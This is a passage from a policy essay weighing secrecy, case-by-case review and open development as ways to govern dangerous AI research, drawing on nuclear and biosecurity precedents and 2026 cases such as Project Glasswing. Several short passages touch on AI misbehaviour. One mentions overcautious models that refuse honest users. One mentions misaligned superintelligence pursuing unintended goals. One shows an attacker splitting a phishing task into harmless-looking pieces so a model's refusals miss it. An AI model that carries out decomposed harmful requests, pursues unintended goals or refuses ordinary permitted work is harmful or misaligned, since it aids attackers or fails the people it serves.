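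The episode is the best evidence that voluntary secrecy can work, but its success depended on a German mistake. The Germans had already thought of using graphite and tested it, so the unpublished paper would only have corrected their error. A competitor that misjudges a new training method today can repeat the test on its own chips and may find the error in weeks.

### Restricted Data

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science free and restricted "related technical information". Legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet atomic spying made them more cautious. The Act they passed in 1946 created a broad category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate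 power.

Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. The only decision left to officials is whether to release it. A private researcher who has never seen a government document can produce Restricted Data, and the law then forbids sharing it with anyone who lacks clearance. As Quist notes, the law could even bar the researcher from possessing it.

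The government seldom had to go to court. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did. Since 1998, regulations have required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

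Congress loosened the system in 1954, because American companies wanted to build power stations and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. Restricted Data was still secret from the moment it was created, but the commission could now release information if publication posed no "undue risk". The 1946 test had been whether publication would adversely affect national security at all. The commission also had to keep reviewing what it could release, and from 1955 it issued permits that let businesses use secret data for civilian work. In Quist's view, these modest amendments reflected a large change, because the United States accepted that helping other countries build reactors might also help them develop weapons, and relied on safeguards to prevent it.

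Mark and Scher use the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for secrecy, while The National Interest (2025), an American foreign-policy magazine, treats the 1954 revision as a precedent for clear, central rules that encourage commercial development. The second reading fits AI better today because AI already has a large civilian industry, whereas no nuclear power industry existed to object when the original law was passed in 1946.

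### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a writer for *The Progressive*, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out from public information how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how the government sued to stop his article in 1979, after the magazine refused to cooperate. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that it was dangerous to put together ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication while the case continued.

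After others published essentially the same information, the government dropped the case and the court lifted the injunction. Quist counts this as the only time the government has sued a private party that refused to comply with the rules on Restricted Data. A temporary order from one trial judge doesn't bind other courts, so whether "born secret" is constitutional remains unsettled.

Morland's method matters more for AI than the outcome does. He combined scattered public facts into an explanation that no single source had given. Language models do this well and can repeat it for any user who asks.

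### Classifying AI research

Under the scheme that Mark and Scher examine, Congress would authorise certain agencies to classify particular kinds of AI research, including work done outside government. Anyone who published that research would face penalties similar to those for publishing other classified information. Developers would also need approval to release their models. Classification covers a risk that release approval does not, since a company could obey every rule about releasing models and still publish a method that lets others build a dangerous model.

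Mark and Scher give three reasons for secrecy. It could keep dangerous methods from criminals and terrorists, stop foreign rivals from benefiting from American research, and slow progress towards misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and pursues goals they did not intend. Governments usually regulate after a disaster, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that if an AI system is more capable than its makers, there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster. They present classification as a worked example of a sound policy, but do not say that it should come first.

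Their historical evidence is weaker. They point out that countries have used nuclear weapons in combat only twice, that nine states have them, and that no widely publicised report describes a non-state group having one. They concede that secrecy may have contributed indirectly. The record would look the same if the main cause were the scarcity of fissile material, as the RAND study of earlier technologies concluded.

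No American agency has the power to run such a scheme. Mark and Scher read recent Supreme Court decisions as requiring Congress to clearly authorize anything so important. They doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them. Courts would also treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify.

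The slow pace of federal rulemaking is another obstacle. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time spent writing the rule, and training methods keep changing in the meantime. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend.

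A born-secret rule would avoid the delay, because new research would become secret without anyone deciding that it should. But Congress would have to define the category in advance. "Atomic weapons" and "fissionable material" are fairly definite terms, but a definition covering future methods of training powerful models could easily include ordinary statistics, and researchers would then break the law without knowing it. Letting officials classify particular methods would be slower, but people would know which methods they could not publish.

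### Models that may already contain nuclear secrets

Congress may not need a new law to cover AI models that reveal how to build a nuclear weapon. Zhang and Henderson argue that the 1954 Act could already apply to them. A chatbot that gives a user a working design may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the design together from public sources, as Morland did. The Act punishes people who share such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

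What counts as secret would depend on whether the model is open or closed. The developer of a closed model can filter its output, so perhaps only the forbidden answers would be secret. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce filters, so Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights, or the part of them that holds the nuclear information, might be "born secret" from the moment training put the information there. Publishing the weights would then be the offence, whereas the 2025 export rule exempted open weights.

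Zhang and Henderson also warn that a developer's own statements could count against it. Judge Warren seems to have inferred that *The Progressive* had reason to expect harm because the article could cause it. Anthropic said in October 2024 that its models were moving substantially closer to posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks. A prosecutor could quote that as proof that the company knew of the risks. If courts agreed, companies would have a reason to say less about the dangers they find, even though safety regulators want to hear about them.

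No court has tested the theory on a model, and the 1998 regulations may weaken it. If officials can't treat private information as Restricted Data until the energy secretary decides in writing that it qualifies, a developer might have little to fear before then. The Act also covers only nuclear information. It would not stop a model from explaining how to attack a computer network, and it doesn't protect the methods used to train models. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and explain how developers should test for nuclear knowledge, especially before they release open weights. Small developers would benefit most, since they lack the private contacts with officials that large laboratories have.

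### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the US government a second legal way to keep private work secret, and it isn't confined to nuclear technology. According to the US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office must keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent if the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security. Each secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it every year for as long as it believes the need continues.

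Some secrecy orders mainly prevent unlawful exports and leave the inventor free to use the technical data in other ways. Others require the inventor to handle the application as classified material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* stresses that the government can impose an order even when a private person or company developed the invention without public money. Violating an order can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

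Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2024. Agencies had imposed 356 of them in the previous 12 months, 168 by the Navy, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 fell on private inventors, who had received 25 the year before and 49 in 2016. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives the most recent count, with 6,543 orders in effect and 18 imposed on private inventors in fiscal year 2025. Most orders cover work that the government paid for, which the Federation describes as the government silencing itself.

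Hansen says that private inventors under a secrecy order can petition the patent office and then appeal, but cannot ask a court to lift the order. They can claim compensation, though it is hard to prove the value of an invention that nobody was allowed to sell. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014 over an order that the Air Force had sought, arguing that the Act violated their freedom of speech. The government lifted the order before the court ruled, so the judge dismissed the constitutional claim without deciding it. The couple settled for $63,000.

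The Act has a gap as a control on AI because it applies only to people who seek patents. A company can keep a better training method as a trade secret, and a researcher can post one online, without applying for a patent. The Act might cover an AI invention with a clear military use, but it would do little about the insights that most worry supporters of classification.

### Why AI research is harder to keep secret

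Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. This weakens the materials analogy less than it might seem, because a chip regulator can ignore everyone without a very large cluster. Secrecy, by contrast, has to cover every person who knows a method and everyone who might rediscover it. Szilard's first plan to keep fission research secret failed because of one French laboratory and a few doubtful Americans. An American secrecy law today would not bind researchers in China.

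Supporters of classification can reply that the law need only bind the organisations most likely to make the important discoveries. Some methods show their value only in very large training runs, which few companies can afford. Those companies already hide many of their methods from competitors, so classification would add clearances and criminal penalties to their existing secrecy. This is a fair answer for the most expensive research, but it doesn't cover ideas that a graduate student can test on a few chips.

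The broad civilian use of AI also makes secrecy difficult. Legislators in 1946 could not separate basic nuclear science from its technical applications, so they restricted almost everything, then relaxed the rules eight years later to meet industry's needs. Separating basic science from applications would be harder for AI, since a method that improves a translation program may also improve a hacking tool, and AI companies would demand looser rules immediately.

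Nuclear secrecy was also backed up by controls on fissile material. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information to show that the government should guard plutonium better. Neither he nor Morland could have built a weapon without fissile material. In contrast, a leaked AI insight reduces the number of chips a developer needs, so it also weakens controls on chips.

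Knowledge of how to make fissile material more cheaply is the closest nuclear equivalent to AI methods that reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous model. The American government took that knowledge very seriously. It stopped the private centrifuge research, and its first formal decision about privately generated data concerned laser enrichment. Those cases support classifying the few AI methods that would reduce hardware needs the most, but they give much less support to secrecy over AI research in general. Phillips concluded that officials should protect the plutonium, and Zhang and Henderson similarly wonder whether governments should worry less about information and more about the later steps towards a weapon.

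Even narrow secrecy could hinder safety. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. They want the United States and China to share comparable safeguards for AI. A classification law could exempt safety research, but officials would have to decide what qualifies, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

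## The case for reviewing dangerous work case by case, as in the life sciences

A government can keep a few dangerous methods from spreading without making a whole field secret. Life scientists have spent two decades building a system in which nearly all research stays open and only certain experiments or results get extra review. Besides publishing the work or classifying it, reviewers can ask for a safer experiment, remove some details, share them only with people who need them, or advise the government not to fund the work.

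The best evidence for case-by-case review is that it needs to affect so few projects. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes two surveys of American research. In one, reviewers read 3,444 of scientists' progress summaries to the National Institutes of Health and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. In the other, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations as possibly more serious, but decided after a second look that nobody could readily use any of them to harm the public. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thinks scientists should want oversight for their own sake, because he expects the first major accident with an engineered pathogen to bring a "draconian reaction" against biomedical research as a whole. AI developers have a similar reason to accept narrow review now, since a legislature is unlikely to write narrow rules just after a disaster.

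### Seven experiments of concern

The American system grew out of the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The report named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making an infectious agent more lethal or making a vaccine useless. Some 400 American institutions already had biosafety committees to oversee work with recombinant DNA, and the report proposed that scientists get these committees' approval before starting any of the seven. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a training course, the report also recommended a second tier, a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and recommended that scientists continue to govern their own publications.

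The committee preferred to build what the National Academies text calls "communication channels," so that scientists and officials would hear about problems early, rather than look for areas of research to prohibit. It also thought that rules for American researchers alone would have little effect, because biological knowledge and tools had already spread widely.

In 2007 the new advisory board defined dual-use research of concern as work that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or military equipment. The word "directly" keeps the category small but lets some harmful work through. Holtcamp gives the example of Arthur Galston, a botany student whose 1943 thesis was on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later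 used his findings to develop the defoliant Agent Orange. A reviewer probably would not have flagged the thesis, and a reviewer of AI research would have the same trouble with a paper on making training cheaper.

### The avian flu papers

The board's hardest case began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study human flu. The US government had paid for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, and officials asked the board for advice.

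In December all 23 board members voted that the journals should publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. The main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and the scientists agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

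The plan never came, and Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency willing to take on the job. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The board then read revised manuscripts with more information on how the viruses spread and concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed. In March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

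The Dutch government used export control, which gave it a legal power over the same paper that the American board lacked. It told Fouchier that his manuscript contained technology covered by the European Union's dual-use export rules, so he needed a licence to send it to an American journal. Fouchier thought basic research was exempt, but he applied under protest, got the licence in April 2012 and published the paper. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without settling the question.

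Critics can fairly call the episode a failure of review, but it had two specific causes. The board saw the work only after it was finished, and Holtcamp observes that it is virtually impossible to control a manuscript once it is written. The board also recommended restricted access when there was nobody to run it. Reviewing proposals instead of papers addresses the first problem, and the White House adopted that remedy in late March 2012.

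### The rules since 2012

The March 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern covered federally funded projects. A project got a closer look if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and might produce one of seven listed effects, such as helping the agent spread. If the project also met the board's 2007 definition, the funding agency weighed the risks and reviewed a plan to reduce them. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the work, refuse or end the funding, or ask the scientists to leave details out of their papers.

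From 2013 the government added a stricter track for experiments that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, finds the same three parts in each version: a trigger that determines which research needs review, principles the research must satisfy, and a decision by somebody above the agency that wants to fund it. He thinks the most important principle was "No Blue Sky", his name for the rule that scientists could not build a pathogen that was unlikely to arise otherwise, because the experiment would create the danger it was meant to prepare for.

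A new policy in May 2024 merged the two tracks but dropped that principle. It defined a result as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the policy also directed institutions with any federal money for life-science research to apply similar oversight to their privately funded scientists. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.

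The replacement, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the results could do serious damage to society. The seven closely follow the effects on the 2012 list, but the new policy drops the list of 15 agents. Scientists may still propose work that might have such a result if reviewers are satisfied that it won't.

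Under the new procedure, the lead scientist declares in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. A single national body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 if the work is urgent. The plan can change the experiment, restrict entry to the laboratory, tighten cybersecurity, limit the sharing of information, and require the scientists to warn a journal before they submit a paper. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. An institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

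NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the 2025 suspension continues until the agencies publish their guidance and set up the national body. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from a University of Minnesota infectious-disease centre, gave mid-November as the planned start. Microbiologists disliked the breadth of the categories. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down some of this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said the outcome could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

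The 2026 policy mostly exempts AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if a model designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Review starts when a scientist proposes to make what the model designed. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI, but the group has no stated power to stop anything. The exemption makes sense if a design can become dangerous only in a laboratory and every laboratory obeys the rules. It gives no protection against someone who downloads the model and works in secret.

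### Three decisions by AI companies

AI developers have no equivalent of these committees, though the executive order of June 2026 offers them voluntary government review. They have made similar decisions on their own, and the first well-known one was about a model that now looks harmless.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, and held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for disinformation and spam. The company published a much smaller version at once and larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI made these decisions alone, based on its judgement about what people might do with the model, and published no threshold that an outsider could have checked.

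Staging let OpenAI watch what happened after each release before deciding on the next, a chance the flu board never had. The evidence was limited, because a lack of abuse with a weak model is a poor guide to what would happen with a stronger one. And since anyone could download the weights, OpenAI could not have reversed any stage that went badly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenAI as promoting the model's abilities while withholding it, and finds the same pattern in Anthropic's behaviour seven years later. A warning that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it, so customers and officials can't easily tell how much of the caution is sincere.

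Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company had seen the model exploit software flaws and find thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Particle News reports that one flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old, and that Anthropic briefed US agencies on what the model could do.

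Anthropic restricted access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company gave access to big technology and cybersecurity firms so that they could strengthen their defences. Nearly 50 partners took part at first, and the company later invited about 150 more. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for the model, explains that automated classifiers watch for misuse by the partners but do not block their requests.

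This is close to what the flu board wanted in 2011, when it had nobody to pass the details on to the right people. A company that hosts a model can do that job itself and later withdraw a partner's access, which is impossible once a virologist has read a method. Restricted access therefore suits closed models better than it suited scientific papers. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* the company's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare. He also expected such abilities to spread before long, so the programme could give the industry some time but not much more.

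Glasswing's weakness is that Anthropic chose the partners. Anyone left out had to wait for others to find and repair the flaws in the software they used, and had no outside body to appeal to. OpenAI did something similar in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached what the company calls a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that OpenAI would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A named threshold is better than the judgement OpenAI relied on for GPT-2, but the company still measured the model against it and decided what should follow.

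The third case concerned knowledge, which is harder to restrict than access to a model. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both had promptly told the US government. The statement omits the algorithms' names, the methods and the exact dates. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, but have not published the standard they used.

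The companies' earlier behaviour suggests where to draw the line. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Mythos Preview had helped find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings did concern cryptography in use, and the companies withheld the method. Whether a finding affects systems in use is a sensible test, and an outside reviewer could apply it.

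The December findings also pass Epstein's "No Blue Sky" test. The researchers did not create the danger, because the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, and the companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. Withholding the method also harms defenders less than it would have in the flu case. A health agency watching for dangerous mutations needs to know which ones to look for, whereas a bank can move to the government's newer "post-quantum" encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, without knowing how the old encryption fails. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Withholding the method does hurt an organisation that can't replace everything at once, because it doesn't know which algorithm to replace first.

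Secrecy also left the public to interpret official hints. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced the discoveries and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in its own notice the same day. The Rupture Brief, a newsletter, notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings rattled markets, and officials and the companies then coordinated statements to calm people down. Two companies whose customers rely on the encryption in question could not withhold their results quietly, the way nuclear physicists could in 1940. A standing review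 body would at least have had one spokesman.

### Private money and outside reviewers

Scientists in the United States comply with life-science review mainly because they want federal grants. Epstein explains that executive policy cannot control what private organisations do with their own money unless Congress has passed a law allowing it. The leading AI companies train their models with private money, so the threat of losing a research grant has little effect on them.

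The 2026 policy for the life sciences partly gets around this. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, whoever pays for it, and report the dangerous projects every year. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and are warned that refusing may affect their chances of future funding and contracts. The government could likewise make review a condition of selling AI to its agencies, though companies that don't want that business could ignore it.

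A statute would close the gap. Epstein suggests that officials might use an existing law on dangerous pathogens, which applies regardless of funding, and define the new category by what a pathogen can do. He warns that such a definition is partly subjective, and that courts might find it too vague for researchers to know what the law forbids. A law covering any model that could "substantially help" a cyberattack would be open to the same challenge. Congress could write a more exact law for AI, but it would then legally require companies to get permission, which would make case-by-case review a kind of licensing.

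AI also lacks a committee to review dangerous work, though biology's own record with such reviews is less impressive than its rules. Between 2017 and 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed only four projects under its policy on potential pandemic pathogens. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the question, and several may have worked at the same place. Epstein isn't reassured, since either the professionals didn't know the definition or the policy was missing most of the work.

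One likely cause is that the people who decided which work needed review had a stake in the decision. Reason (2025) complains that even the 2024 policy let funding agencies such as NIH decide which experiments qualified for tougher scrutiny, and says that fully independent oversight would need an act of Congress. Ebright argues that scientists have produced no meaningful self-regulation. An AI company has a stronger conflict of interest than funding agencies or scientists, because delaying a release costs it sales.

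Still, an outside board would be much less likely to miss one of the largest AI training runs than one experiment among thousands of grants, because those runs are few, expensive and hard to hide. Outsiders could also bring knowledge that developers lack. Holtcamp describes researchers who created a mousepox strain that killed mice normally resistant to the virus. The same technique might have made smallpox more dangerous, but neither the scientists nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about who might hold smallpox. AI developers face a similar problem when they guess which governments or gangs could use a new attack. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials before December's statement, so they could draw on people who may know.

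### When a model's abilities become known

Scientists proposing a flu experiment can tell reviewers which virus they will use and what change they hope to make. A developer proposing to train a general-purpose model could say little more than that it should be better at most things. The developer may discover that the model can break into computers only by testing it after training.

Some biologists have made the same complaint about their own rules, arguing that they wouldn't need to do an experiment if they could know its result beforehand. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment can't wait for the results, and that the only alternative to anticipating reasonably is to "unreasonably anticipate". His answer partly works for AI. After Mythos Preview, any expert would expect a larger model built by similar methods to be good at hacking, so there is a "non-trivial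 likelihood" of that by any reading. But the first model with some new dangerous skill would still get through.

For closed models, reviewers can make up for this by reviewing the model again before release. A trained model on a company's servers is easier to contain than a manuscript on its way to a journal, so a late review can still be useful. An open-weight release is more like publishing the flu papers, because reviewers can't reverse it. They would also have to consider what capabilities others could add through further training.

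However, a review before release would have come too late for the cryptographic weaknesses, because unreleased models found them and the dangerous knowledge existed as soon as researchers read the results. The biologists' 24-hour rule would handle that situation better. A developer could test for a short list of abilities during training and internal use, stop when one appeared, and report it to an outside reviewer within a day. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported "promptly", but they have kept the dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how long they took.

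## The case for open development, with controls on use

Licensing, classification and expert review require permission before a model or method reaches the public. Supporters of open development would drop that requirement for almost all AI work. They want governments to punish harmful uses and strengthen likely targets, such as hospital networks. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread only as fast as organisations could learn to use them. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

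### Why they would leave development open

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. An attacker who wants an employee's password might ask a model to scan social media, pick a target and write a persuasive email. Each task is ordinary by itself, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. A model made to refuse anything suspicious will turn away honest marketers, while the attacker asks for the pieces separately. Mail filters and browser warnings work better because they act where the attack happens, regardless of who wrote the message.

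The two men use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They think such policies can't last because many organisations already know how to train capable models, governments can easily afford the falling cost, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. A country that relied on keeping models scarce would also be badly prepared if a thief stole the weights or a rival caught up.

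Restrictions would leave the strongest models with fewer companies. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms of the 2000s, which exploited the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows. If most applications relied on one or two models, an attacker who found a weakness in one could use it against every application built on that model. Only researchers at the companies that hold the models would have the deep access that safety research needs. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a government busy guarding models may neglect the weak infrastructure that makes cyberattacks damaging.

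Companies make a similar argument. The industry letter of July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can read and correct open-source code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. The signatories also have their own interests. According to Masnick (2026), a writer at the news site Techdirt, Nvidia organised the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so its support is poor evidence about risk. Anthropic did not sign, but it has never released an open-weight model, so its refusal is not much better as evidence.

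More evidence supports the argument about defence. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They discuss fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

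A badly written control can hurt defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries added "intrusion software" to their export control lists. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, a cybersecurity company, says the wording accidentally covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the power such controls give governments. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule such measures out, but want stronger justification for each of these features. By that standard they consider chip export controls modest, and they think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object much more strongly to permanent licensing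 of models.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, older tools or other models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a test for it in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
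5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increased it.

One of the paper's examples is the automated search for software flaws as of early 2024. Attackers ranged from lone hackers to governments. They already had fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins, and needed only one usable flaw, while defenders had to worry about all of them. Defenders had the same search tools, layers of protection, and "bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

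At the fourth step, the paper found no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models. A closed model wasn't clearly safer, because its developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search from an engineer's. At the fifth step, language models were already helping fuzzers test more code. The paper concluded that open models added little risk, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

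The same test led to a different conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and these models had already done a great deal of harm. Yet the paper did not recommend restricting the underlying models, which could run on a phone and had already spread too widely for that. It favoured action against models tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images. A high marginal risk is therefore a reason to act, but the best time to act may still be after release.

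NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts only the risks that a new open model would add to those from models already released. If each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass this test while the total danger grows a great deal. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. A regulator could account for the cumulative increase by comparing new models with what was available on a fixed date. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* acknowledges that the test also leaves out a model's benefits and any danger that nobody has thought of yet.

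### When publishing helps defenders

The claim that openness helps defence comes largely from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software company about a flaw before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe noted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that both sides of the argument over GPT-2 had borrowed ideas from that practice. They asked when publication makes people safer, and whether AI research meets those conditions.

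Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, an effective remedy exists, and the remedy can reach everyone who needs it.

Software flaws usually meet those conditions. Attackers may well find a flaw without help. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

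Publishing research can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing nuclear engineering research in the 1960s would have been worse still, because a centrifuge design could have helped India or Pakistan make a bomb without helping anyone build a better bunker.

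Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be hard to fix because AI imitates people. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. A detector might recognise the fake, but someone would have to monitor phone calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh that harm against the other benefits of open science.

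They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Asking this about model releases would stop a long series of small steps from passing unnoticed.

### What the 2026 models change

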